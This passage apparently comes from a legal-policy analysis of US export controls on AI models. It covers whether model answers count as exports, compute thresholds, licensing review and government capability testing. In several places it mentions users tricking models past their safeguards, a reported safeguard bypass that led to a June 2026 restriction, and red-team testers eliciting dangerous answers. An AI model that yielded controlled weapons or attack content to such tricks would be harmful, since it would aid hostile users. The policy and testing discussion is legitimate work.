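The two methods could easily give different results. A model might recite a controlled specification that is useless without a factory, and the legal test would count that as a positive result. Another model might use only textbook physics to help an engineer find the mistakes in a design. None of its answers would be controlled, but the engineer might gain far more from them than from the specification. Just Security itself describes the greatest future danger as an on-demand consultant that can revise designs and solve problems. A test that classifies answers one at a time would measure that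 danger poorly.

### Whether the developer is the exporter

If an answer is an export, someone is responsible for getting permission to send it. Just Security argues that this is the developer, at least when one company both develops a closed model and offers it to users. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a foreign person receives controlled information from a model, an export takes place.
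2. The exporter is responsible for getting authorization.
3. The foreign user can't be the exporter, because the user is the recipient.
4. Under the EAR, the exporter is whoever has the authority to "determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". The ITAR do not define the word but seem to assume something similar.
5. The company that runs the model has this authority, because it chooses the safeguards and decides who gets access.
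6. The company is therefore the exporter.

Civil liability under export law is strict, so the government does not have to prove that the developer was at fault. The developer is not automatically excused even if a user tricked the model into answering.

The first premise is fairly secure. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order accepts that an answer is obviously released to the user, even if the model is not. But it adds that answers nobody has asked for do not exist yet, and BIS does not treat potential access as a release. The premise therefore supports penalties for answers a model has given, but not a license requirement for every answer it might give.

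The third premise needs qualifying, because under BIS's password rule a recipient can be responsible for a release. A user who defeats a model's safeguards resembles a hacker who breaks into a database, although the developer has invited the public to use the model and sends the answer from its own server.

A better objection rests on BIS's 2009 opinion, in which BIS told a cloud provider that it was not the exporter of results its customers took away. The developer can argue that it is in the same position, since the customer chooses the question and nobody at the company reads the answer before it goes out. The comparison is good when a customer uploads its own radar drawings and asks the model to correct them. It is much weaker when the customer brings only a question, because the controlled information then comes from the developer's product, whereas a provider that rents out bare computing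 power supplies no such information.

The argument therefore seems right when the model supplies the information, but doubtful when the user supplied it. It also doesn't cover several common arrangements. If another company builds the model into its own product and chooses the customers, that company may be the exporter instead. If an American in Ohio gets the answer, no export occurs until that person shares it with a foreigner. And if someone in São Paulo runs an open-weight model on their own computer, nobody has sent the answer from the United States, so it is hard to see who could have exported it.

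### When public information is not a defense

Just Security gives three reasons why the exclusions for published and public-domain information may not cover a model's answers. A developer would likely argue that the answers are public because models learn largely from public text.

Most importantly, a model can write something new. Suppose ten public papers each describe one step in making a controlled sensor. A model could fill the gaps between the steps and combine them into a complete procedure that nobody has published.

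Steptoe was more doubtful in 2024. It asked whether a model that only compiles public data produces anything beyond what is already public, and warned that treating a compilation as controlled would go well beyond BIS's existing guidance. This objection is strong when the model only puts known facts in order, since a patient reader could do the same in a library, but it does not apply when the model works out a missing step itself. Steptoe expected the question to matter more as models became able to produce new ideas, which they now can.

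The ITAR's exclusion is also narrower than the EAR's, so text that a model repeats word for word from a public website could be excluded from the EAR but still controlled under the ITAR.

A reply to one person is not a publication, even though anyone can ask the same question, because the answers vary and most go to a single user. But the EAR's exclusion for published information is broad enough that an unclassified answer becomes published once a user posts it on an open website, even though the developer may have needed a license to send it to that user.

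Helping someone with a weapon may be legally risky even when the information used is public. The law firm Hinckley Allen (2023) notes that, in addition to technical data, the ITAR restrict services to foreign persons developing AI-based weapons. A long exchange in which a model helps a foreign engineer repair a missile looks much like a defense service, but it is untested whether the model's help counts as a service provided by the company.

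Developers may also have a constitutional defense. Mark and Scher (2025) accept in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the First Amendment may give some protection to what models write. This defense is easier to make for answers than for weights, because people read answers.

### The developers' trilemma

An export specialist may need hours to decide whether a piece of technical text is controlled. The rules for sharing it also depend on the reader's nationality and location, which a model usually can't verify. In Just Security's examples, the same information might need no license for a Canadian in Canada, require one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia.

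Just Security concludes that developers have three bad options. They can try to classify every answer as the model writes it, which they can't do reliably. They can block whole subjects, such as aerospace and advanced manufacturing, which would make the model useless to many students and engineers. Or they can do neither and risk breaking the law.

A rough calculation shows how hard the first two options are at scale. OpenAI had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to a letter from its chief global affairs officer to the White House (Lehane, 2025). If each user sends one request a week, and one request in a million leads to an unlicensed export, there would be 800 violations a week. A filter that catches 99 percent of them would still let through 8 a week, or more than 400 a year. If the filter also wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests, it would refuse about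 8 million of them every week.

The trilemma exists only if the law requires perfection. A developer can prevent controlled answers reasonably well by blocking a few dangerous subjects, watching for suspicious patterns of questions and checking the identity of customers who want more access. Steptoe also suggests choosing training data carefully and using "concept erasure", which removes a particular subject from a trained model. These measures would stop many controlled answers, but under strict liability the developer would still be responsible for the rest.

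### Guidance and risk-based enforcement

Just Security therefore proposes that BIS and the State Department set strict standards for the most sensitive technologies and more lenient ones for ordinary dual-use technologies. The agencies would also consider whether foreign models give the same answers. Developers would get incentives to build good internal controls and report problems.

This is better than treating every controlled answer alike. But officials could not set the priorities from the munitions list alone, because it does not rank weapons by how much a model would help someone make them. They would also have to test models, including foreign ones, and check whether the answers were correct.

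Neither agency appears to have published guidance on model answers by early December 2026. The November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deals with chips and rented computing power. The June letter to Anthropic comes closest to an official position. On Mayer Brown's narrower reading, BIS wanted to stop the models' offensive cyber answers, not to claim power over AI models in general. Rozenshtein's theory that such answers are technology relies on the fact that the EAR already cover equipment and software for cyberattacks. But Lutnick did not mention individual answers or connect them to any such item, so other developers can't use the letter to decide which answers need a license.

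British law may offer a way to avoid sorting answers one by one. According to Azman's *Owning the Code, Losing Control*, an exporter in Britain may need a license for an AI system if it knows or suspects that the system's outputs could support a program for weapons of mass destruction. The exporter judges the system once, before supplying it, which is much easier to administer. However, "could support" might describe almost any capable model.

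### Foreign staff and internal models

Developers' employees often use models before the safeguards are finished, and these models may be more capable than the public ones. If the engineer who moved from Iran to Canada asks such a model about a missile seeker, an answer that contains controlled technical information could be a deemed export to Canada, and also to Iran if the ITAR apply.

Just Security recommends addressing this problem with technology control plans, which universities, national laboratories and defense companies already use. A plan sets out who may see controlled information and how the organization will enforce those limits. An AI developer's plan would include personnel screening, computer and building security, training, regular audits, and logs of how staff use internal models.

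Such plans are practical because an employer, unlike the operator of a public chatbot, knows who its users are. They will work less well than in a missile factory, where the company can label the controlled drawings and lock them away. A model's controlled text does not exist until somebody asks for it, so the company may discover a violation only afterwards, in the logs. A sensible plan would let only authorized staff question unfiltered models about weapons. However, Steptoe warns that restricting positions solely by national origin or citizenship may violate anti-discrimination law.

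Safety testing makes the conflict worse, because testers deliberately try to get dangerous answers. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes the problem for biological weapons. Many of the best experts are foreign, and sharing a prompt, an answer or a test report with them may count as an export, even within the same office. A license can take a month or more, while developers often want to finish testing within weeks, so they may leave out the foreign experts or test less.

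The EAR reduce the problem by not requiring a license to export certain biological technology to the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR are less flexible, because their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover controlled information about biological agents. The agencies that administer the two sets of regulations can both grant authorizations that last several years, which would help a developer that uses the same experts repeatedly.

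Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that liability for answers also gives developers a reason to test, since a company that might be punished for what its model writes should want to know beforehand what it can write. They propose exemptions for approved organizations that screen their staff, keep records for the government and accept audits. Lehane asked more broadly for a general authorization for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and "other sensitive domains", or for confirmation that developers don't need one.

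The narrower proposal is better because the government could inspect the records and withdraw the exemption from a careless company. But the proposal does not cover conventional weapons. A developer repeating the Law Reform Institute's test with a British radar engineer might still need the State Department's approval before showing the engineer the model's answers.

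## What the controls measure in place of capability

Officials can apply nearly all of the controls described so far without testing the model. They look at how much computing power went into training it, who will use it, or what its developer built it for, all of which are easier to observe. Each is a proxy for military capability and depends on an assumption about how it relates to what a model can do. If that assumption is wrong, a control can miss a dangerous model or restrict a harmless one.

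### Training compute

ECCN 4E091 covered closed weights whose training took at least 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the standard argument for thresholds of this kind:

1. As developers use more compute, a model's errors in predicting its data fall in a regular way, known as a scaling law.
2. Models that make fewer such errors tend to be more capable.
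3. More capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them.
4. Training compute is therefore a rough guide to risk.

The argument is about general-purpose models, and it works much less well for the small networks that armies use for single tasks. Take an illustrative network that finds vehicles or ships in photographs. *FlowDet* (2025), a paper on traffic cameras, lists common detectors that need between about 100 and 260 billion operations to process one image. At 10^11 operations per image, tripled for training, a developer who passes 300 times through a million images uses:

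3 × 10^11 × 10^6 × 300 = 9 × 10^19 operations

This is about a million times below the threshold. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A single chip could therefore train the detector in half a week, or in a little over a week at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. BIS could not have fixed this by lowering the threshold, because a limit of 10^19 operations would also cover much of what students and small companies train, including detectors for potholes and crop disease.

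In a similar real case, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found a public dataset of Chinese origin called *Zhousidun* in 2023. It contained 608 images, mostly of American destroyers, with boxes drawn around the ships' radars and missile launchers. *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) describes training an ordinary detector on 557 of the images, in 200 passes, using ten old chips. Based on *FlowDet*'s figure for that detector, the training took about 5.5 × 10^16 operations, and the threshold is nearly two billion times as high.

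The detector scored 0.93 out of 1 on the remaining images, but only 0.45 on computer-generated views of a destroyer at sea, where it found about a quarter of the radars and launchers. From angles like a satellite's, it found 18 percent. The researchers doubted that any military would use it, though they expected, without testing it, that some real images and better training methods could make it powerful. The experiment suggests that the detector was limited by the developer's lack of good pictures of destroyers, which no compute threshold measures. It doesn't show that a tiny training run produces a useful weapon.

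Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that governments have concentrated on whether large models might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and have neglected intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where armies already use AI. Gospel and Lavender, which Israel's military used to select targets in Gaza, are not large general-purpose models. This is a good objection to using a compute threshold as the main control on military AI. But *Mind the Gap* goes too far in calling the correlation between compute and capability false, because there is good evidence of one for general-purpose models.

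### Gains that an operation count misses

Even among general-purpose models, training compute has become a less informative measure of capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with staff from Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model probably built on it. OpenAI trained o1 further in reasoning, which likely took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on a set of hard science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on difficult mathematics problems. Part of the gain came from o1 generating longer reasoning before it answered.

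BIS did count this later training, but it gave every operation the same weight. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and a tenth as many for reasoning training, the total would be 9.9 × 10^25. The model would still fall just outside the entry, even though the reasoning training had made it far better.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that rules based on the scale of pre-training, including the January 2025 export control, would lose their effect as companies found other ways to improve models. This criticism is partly unfair, because 4E091 also counted post-training and some synthetic data. But Caputo is right that a fixed number of operations yields more capability as methods improve.

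Distillation is a harder case. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that a distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 86 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition. Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, scored 85.7 percent and, by the paper's figures, took nearly 60,000 times as much compute to train.

The comparison of scores is striking, but the compute ratio is misleading because it seems to count only the distillation run and leave out the small model's original training. If the two models were originally trained on similar amounts of text, the larger one needed less than three times as much compute, because it uses only about 22 billion parameters for each token. BIS's method would also have counted the small model's original training, but not the training of the model it learned from, because DeepSeek had published that model's weights.

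Users can also improve a trained model's results by giving it more computation at run time, so that it can reason for longer or make many attempts at the same problem. If a model writes working attack code in 5 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who runs it 50 times has a 92 percent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help most with tasks like hacking, where the attacker can easily check which attempt worked.

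Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the main compute thresholds in Europe and the United States do not count computation at run time. Ansari suggests that an ability that normally takes 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24 if the model uses more computation at run time. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The user also has to pay for the extra computation on every task, which a state can afford for a few important targets.

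Run-time computation also makes capability tests harder to interpret. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that one score at one setting cannot describe what a leading model can do, and recommends reporting performance across a range of computing budgets. A model may seem to stop improving only because the testers ended its run. A single benchmark score would therefore still be a proxy for capability, although a better one than the operation count.

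### Large models with little military use

Compute can also overstate how dangerous a model is. If a company used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that generates films, the weights would have fallen under 4E091. An army could find some use for the model, perhaps in propaganda, but it would do little to help the army find targets or break into networks.

The same error arises as models age. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, recommends raising this to 10^26 because the lower figure catches older models that probably pose no such risk. But better training methods now let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. No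 single threshold can exclude the older large models and also cover efficient future ones.

Under European law, the Commission can designate an AI model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if its training compute is below the legal threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses a biology model in this position, whose training took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold. ECCN 4E091 had no such provision and did not apply to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, whatever their capabilities.

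### The defense of compute

The best argument for using compute as the measure is practical. Developers know their compute budget before there is a model to test, the count takes little effort to calculate, and outsiders can check it in more than one way. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both an estimate based on the model's size and data and one based on their chips. For example, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would occupy 50,000 H100 chips for about 70 days at 40 percent of full speed. A developer that reported a much smaller total would have trouble reconciling it with its cloud bills.

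Compute counts are still open to some dispute. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to count compute, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not always track exactly how much they use. But such disputes are much easier to settle than one like the June 2026 argument over how serious Fable 5's bypass was.

Compute also remains a fair guide to the upper limit of a general-purpose model's performance, though not to how well a small ship detector works. That limit matters if an adversary might steal a general-purpose model's weights and improve them. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examined the best results developers had achieved by further training models of different sizes. Those results rose consistently with the compute used for pre-training, even though the original models' results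 often didn't follow this trend.

Heim and Koessler would use a threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer testing. They accept precautionary restrictions based on compute if regulators can lift those that prove unnecessary. Erben and colleagues similarly want to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models for scrutiny.

Under 4E091, by contrast, the compute count determined whether the weights needed a license. The maker of the film model could not have avoided the license requirement by showing that its model had no military use. The defenders make a good case for using compute to choose which general-purpose models to test, but they do not defend using it instead of testing.

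### The user

Controls on military end users are based on the assumption that a military customer will use a model for military purposes and become more capable as a result. Military use is usually a reasonable assumption, but the gain in capability depends on what the customer already has, which can't be learned from a name on a list. An exporter would need a license to send a closed model to a Russian brigade even if the brigade already ran a better open-weight model and would gain almost nothing. The same requirement would apply to a model that doubled the brigade's ability to find targets.

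A user can also hide behind another company. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites *Financial Times* reporting that iFlytek and SenseTime, two Chinese AI companies under US sanctions, gained access to restricted chips through a cloud company. Other Chinese firms bought chips through subsidiaries that were not on the Entity List. A subsidiary can pass on a model even more easily than a chip.

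Sometimes nobody can identify the military user even after finding the work. The account that posted the destroyer images appeared to belong to someone at ShanghaiTech University. The Berkeley researchers could not tell whether the person was an academic, a navy scientist or an undergraduate hoping for a job in the defense industry. They also warned against assuming that, of the three, the navy scientist would have built the best detector.

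User controls have an important advantage over compute thresholds because they apply to small models. Sending the illustrative detector to Russian military intelligence requires a license under section 744.22, even though its training took only 9 × 10^19 operations. Checking a name is also easy, and who uses a model matters in its own right. A coast guard and a hostile navy could use the same detector for very different purposes, and testing the detector would not reveal which of them had it.

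### The purpose of the design

The "specially designed" test in arms export law depends on the premise that a model built for a military task will be better at it than one built for something else.

Computer vision provides some evidence that a focused design can make up for a much smaller size. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) compares two non-military models that mark out objects in pictures, a skill useful for both assessing damaged buildings and selecting targets. UniLSeg, a specialized model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a standard test, while PaliGemma, a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters, scored 73.4.

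The evidence for language models is more mixed. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) further trained an open 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI on 1.6 million question-and-answer records drawn from military documents. They compared the resulting model, EdgeRunner, with GPT-5, at the time one of the best general-purpose models, on infantry tactics, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. They ran each of the four tests at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner won three of the twelve comparisons, GPT-5 won two, and the other seven showed no significant difference.

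The compute threshold would not have come close to covering EdgeRunner. Even if every parameter counted, its original training would have needed more than 800 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Caputo cites an estimate that the world's usable text totals about 300 trillion tokens.

EdgeRunner's developers sell the model and keep the test questions secret for national security reasons, so outsiders can't easily check the results. Three of the tests were small. On the 142 cyber questions, EdgeRunner made about 39 percent more errors than GPT-5 at the medium setting, but the uncertainty was too large to tell which model was better. Most of the questions came from official documents much like those used in training, and answering them is a different task from planning an attack. The study is reasonable evidence that a small specialized model can learn military doctrine about as well as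 a leading general one. It is also evidence against the design premise, since GPT-5 did about as well without being built for military use.

Civilian models can have military uses too. Gupta, Walker and Reddie argue that a model built to detect illegal fishing boats can equally identify military vessels, so controlling the military use would make the civilian tool less useful. They are clearly right about finding ships, since warships and trawlers both stand out against the sea, but identifying them is harder. *Satellite Imagery and AI* (2023) describes a fishing monitor that detects lights at night in images where each pixel covers 750 meters. It runs on an ordinary computer with 2 gigabytes of memory, but it could not distinguish a destroyer from a large trawler, and a warship could avoid detection by turning off its lights. A model that uses radar or sharper images would be more useful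 to a navy, even if its developer intended it only for protecting fish.

A model designed for military use can also perform poorly. A detector trained only on labels of the radars and launchers on American destroyers has an obvious military purpose, but it missed about three-quarters of them in realistic images. A control based on purpose could cover that detector and leave out a much better ship finder built for a fisheries agency.

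Still, the test is practical for a model with a single use, such as in a missile seeker. It also protects developers of ordinary civilian products, who would otherwise need a license whenever an army found a use for their work.

### Combining the proxies

A government could combine these proxies, but each combination produces different mistakes. If an export needed a license only when a large model went to a military user, the small detector could be exported without one. If either condition were enough, the film company would need a license to send its weights to a foreign cinema chain. Adding a design test would cover the seeker but not the fisheries model. Officials would still have to test some models to learn which mistakes matter most.

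No combination of export controls would cover the exporting country's own forces, because supplying them at home is not an export, however well the model works. The controls also would not cover an army that builds and uses its own system. They would not stop American civilians from using a model at home that would need a license to export, even to attack computer networks, although other laws may punish such attacks.

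| Control | What officials look at | What this misses | Whom it never reaches, besides American users and US forces at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 (repealed) | Training operations, whether the weights are public, and where the recipient has its headquarters | Small specialized models and gains at run time | People who download open weights, and online subscribers |
| Section 744.21 | Military use or user and, for China and four other countries, whether the item is on a list | How much the model helps, and buyers who hide their military ties | Armies of countries the section does not cover, and Chinese units that buy unlisted models |
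| Section 744.22 | Military-intelligence use or user | How much the model helps, and buyers who hide their intelligence ties | Civilian spy agencies with no military-intelligence role |
| Entity List | The organization's name | How much the model helps, and subsidiaries with other names | Organizations that BIS has not listed |
| June 2026 letter to Anthropic (withdrawn) | Whether the model is Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and the user's nationality | Other models with similar abilities | Foreign users of other companies' models |
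| Section 744.24 | The amount of computing power and where the customer has its headquarters | What the customer's model can do, and small training runs | Chinese customers who use chips located in the United States |
| ITAR | The purpose of the design or a function on the munitions list | General-purpose models that do the same job | Foreign armies that adapt open general-purpose models without American help |
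| 2020 control on geospatial software (apparently lapsed) | Four features of the training software | Similar software that lacks one of the features | Buyers of networks that someone has already trained |

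## Whether licensing brings capability assessment with it

Compute counts, customer lists and design tests determine only which exports need a license. A defender of export controls could reply that the assessment comes afterwards, when officials decide whether to grant one. The argument has five steps:

1. A license requirement exists to keep a foreign military from getting items that would make it stronger.
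2. To decide on an application, officials must judge how much the item would add to that military's capability.
3. For an AI model, they can't judge this without evidence of what the model can do.
4. The licensing process gathers that evidence from the applicant and from expert departments.
5. Officials therefore assess every model that goes through licensing, and a separate testing system would mostly repeat their work.

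The regulations give this argument some support. For items on the Commerce Control List that are controlled for national security reasons, BIS applies a presumption of denial to exports that would make a "material contribution" to the weapons systems of China and certain other countries. Officials also consider how significant the item is for the importing country's weapons capabilities. To judge this sensibly for an AI model, they would need to know what the model can do.

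### When officials need to judge capability

Officials can often decide an application without considering capability. A general-purpose model is EAR99, so the national security policy does not apply to it, and an exporter usually needs a license only because of who the customer is. If the customer is the GRU, BIS starts from a presumption of denial and can refuse the application regardless of how capable the model is.

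BIS can also approve an export without judging capability. It generally approves exports of national security items to most countries unless there is a significant risk that someone will divert them to a country of concern. Even for some countries of concern, it generally approves items that are for civilian use or that would not add significantly to military potential. An official who is satisfied that a hospital will use an item for medicine therefore does not have to assess the item's military potential.

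Capability matters most when the customer is neither clearly harmless nor clearly hostile, such as a university with a missile laboratory. The argument depends on officials having good evidence in those cases.

### Who reviews an application

Under BIS's *Part 750*, officials consider the item, its end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. The Defense, State and Energy departments may review any application. Defense deals mainly with encryption and items controlled for national security or regional stability. Energy deals with nuclear items. State covers a wider range that includes missile technology and sanctions. The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* also lists the Director of National Intelligence among the officials the president relies on.

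These departments have much of the expertise a serious assessment would need. Energy oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, and Defense studies which capabilities foreign militaries lack. But the published procedure does not require any of them to run the model.

BIS has nine days to act on an application or refer it to the other departments, which then have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the dispute can go through three committees to the president. The time allowed for each decision and appeal adds up exactly to the overall limit:

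9 + 30 + 14 + 5 + 11 + 5 + 11 + 5 = 90 days

Departments have 30 days to review an application, which is long enough for a useful test, and the clock stops while the applicant answers a department's request for missing information. But a department has to give reasons and cite a legal basis only if it recommends denial. If it sends nothing within 30 days, it is treated as having no objection, so BIS could approve the export of a model that nobody at the Defense Department had examined.

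Specialist groups advise on missile, nuclear, chemical and biological, and remote-sensing cases, but BIS lists no such group for AI. The missile group could still review a general-purpose model going to a missile maker, because it also handles unlisted items intended for worrying end uses.

Reviewers may not see all the evidence the government already has. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has urged BIS to give the other departments all relevant information and to consult them before changing a license's conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

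### What an applicant must submit

The other possible source of evidence is the applicant. BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748—Unique Application and Submission Requirements* lists the extra information that particular kinds of application must contain. An exporter of technology must write a letter of explanation covering the parties, the place of use, the type of technology, its intended uses, its technical scope and whether comparable foreign technology is available. If weights count as technology, a developer would have to write such a letter, but the letter would not have to include any test results.

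The question about foreign technology gives the developer a reason to include some capability test results. It might show, for example, that its model is no better at hacking than Kimi K3. But a developer that wants a license will choose results that make its model look ordinary. A false or misleading statement voids a license, which discourages lying but does not make anyone look for dangerous abilities.

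BIS does require measurements for some hardware. Applicants seeking to export certain machine tools must supply slide motion test results, the machine's positioning accuracy, and the method used to measure that accuracy.

BIS has also created a testing requirement for AI chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, allows case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial for applications to send chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China or Macau. Among other conditions, an independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must test every shipment, or a sample of it, before export. The laboratory checks that the chips' processing power and memory speed are no higher than the applicant stated.

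BIS can require independent testing as part of a license application. But the laboratory only confirms a chip's specifications and does not estimate what the chip would add to a foreign military. Before a laboratory could test models, officials would have to choose what to measure.

No published step in the licensing process requires anyone to test an AI model. Officials can ask for tests, and CAISI is in the same department as BIS, so licensing gives them an opportunity to assess a model. But even if BIS tested every model it licensed, it would test very few, because developers don't need a license to publish weights, sell models domestically or export EAR99 models to most customers.

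### The order of events in June 2026

In the Anthropic case, the restriction came first, based on Amazon's report. Yet, as the policy institute CEPA points out, two governments had already reviewed Fable 5.

Testing then helped end the restriction. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Lutnick allowed selected organizations to use Mythos 5 again after deciding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Four days later, CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quoted his statement that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

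The license requirement did lead to more testing, which a defender of the five-step argument could count as a success. But the tests that Anthropic and the government have described concerned the safeguards. The government has published no results on how foreign military intelligence might use the models, which was the question Lutnick had raised. The relief also came from negotiations with one company, without the interagency review that a license application receives.

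### Testing outside export law

CAISI does most of its work with developers under voluntary agreements that are separate from licensing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other departments can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

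President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 created another route to capability assessment. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber defense agency 60 days to set it up. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role.

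The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", which the NSA's director uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners.

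Some descriptions overstate the scope of the order's disclaimer about licensing, which specifies only that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing a model. The government keeps any powers it has under other laws, so Lutnick's letter ten days later was consistent with the order's wording, if not its spirit.

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or say when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished in October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

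CAISI is also small. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that CAISI's operating budget is $15 million and cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that it needs $84 million a year to do the work the administration has planned for it. An office this small could not test every important model in every military field, even if the law required it to.

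### Whether the tests cover conventional weapons

The executive order deals only with cyber abilities. These matter in war, but the order does not mention targeting, guided weapons, electronic warfare or battle planning. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) likewise describes the finished framework as a test of hacking.

CAISI's coverage is harder to establish. NIST's May announcement refers to "national security-related capabilities and risks" without listing them. When the Commerce Department announced the TRAINS Taskforce in November 2024, it listed conventional military capabilities among the taskforce's subjects, along with nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. CAISI may therefore test models for battlefield uses in classified settings, but it does not appear to have published any results. Its joint test of Kimi K3 with Britain measured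 hacking ability.

Developers' own tests for weapons risks focus on weapons of mass destruction. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, developers usually evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together.

It makes sense to start with these subjects because the worst outcomes are catastrophic, and hacking is fairly easy to score because attack code either works or doesn't. Testing how well a model picks targets requires realistic sensor data, military experts and probably classified information. But most of the weapons that export officials worry about are conventional, and officials would learn little from a good score on a biology or hacking test about whether a model would help an army find tanks.

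### How export rules can obstruct testing

Export rules can also make testing harder. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how testers check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The testers ask it factual questions, give it long tasks such as designing a pathogen's genetic sequence and writing matching laboratory instructions, and have it engineer harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones. Sharing this material with foreign experts may count as an export, as may later discussions of how to repair the safeguards. A single round of testing with experts of different nationalities could therefore require several authorizations from two agencies.

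Americans who test models may also face a legal problem. BIS restricts the services Americans can provide when they know those services "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues worry that this could deter a tester from trying to make a model describe the steps toward a weapon. They argue that good-faith testing should not count as such a service and ask BIS to confirm this. BIS should, because a short notice would remove the doubt without allowing anyone to help a real weapons program.

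One exception to the license requirement covers some transfers to foreign government agencies that work with the United States or its allies on biodefense or on stopping the spread of weapons. It might cover Britain's AI Security Institute, but it would not cover a private British company doing the same tests commercially.

The June letter created a much wider obstacle because it applied to every foreign person. While the restriction lasted, Anthropic would have needed a license to let the British institute test either model. The new voluntary framework may cause a similar problem. Conner reports that it is unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

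There is little evidence that export rules have stopped tests. Bloomfield and colleagues rely mainly on legal reasoning and describe no developer that abandoned a test. Foreign testers also do work on American models. The best practical evidence is OpenAI's request for a general authorization, in which Lehane complained of "a lengthy license approval process" even for vetted staff. Companies have an interest in asking for fewer rules, but OpenAI asked for a narrow change that would help it find dangerous abilities.

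### Whether the threat of control helps testers

The threat of export controls might persuade developers to give testers earlier access. The law firm HSF Kramer argues that the possibility of sudden controls makes staying out of the voluntary review risky for developers.

Events after the June letter fit this view. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes the request to OpenAI as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

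Developers were already giving the government access before the June letter. Anthropic had cooperated with government testing of Fable 5, and the model was restricted anyway. Other developers could reasonably conclude that cooperation offers little protection. If a report of one bypass can shut down a product worldwide, developers also have a reason not to look for bypasses, or at least not to write them down.

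The government offered little certainty in return for access. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release its model, Axios reports. Christopher Padilla, a Commerce Department export official under George W. Bush, criticized the administration's "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. The threat of restriction would do more to encourage testing if developers knew in advance which results would lead to one.

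The government could also reward companies for cooperating. Lehane proposed that Congress protect those that work with CAISI from state laws on frontier model safety. This would give developers a reason to invite testers without making them fear the results. But a company could earn the protection just by taking part, even if the results were alarming, and the states would lose the power to respond.

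### Tying controls to test results

The simplest way to connect controls to testing would be to adapt the January chip rule. Before deciding on an application to export a powerful model, BIS could require a test by an independent laboratory, with the Defense and Energy departments choosing the tasks. BIS could probably do this without a new law, but the test would apply only to exports that already need a license.

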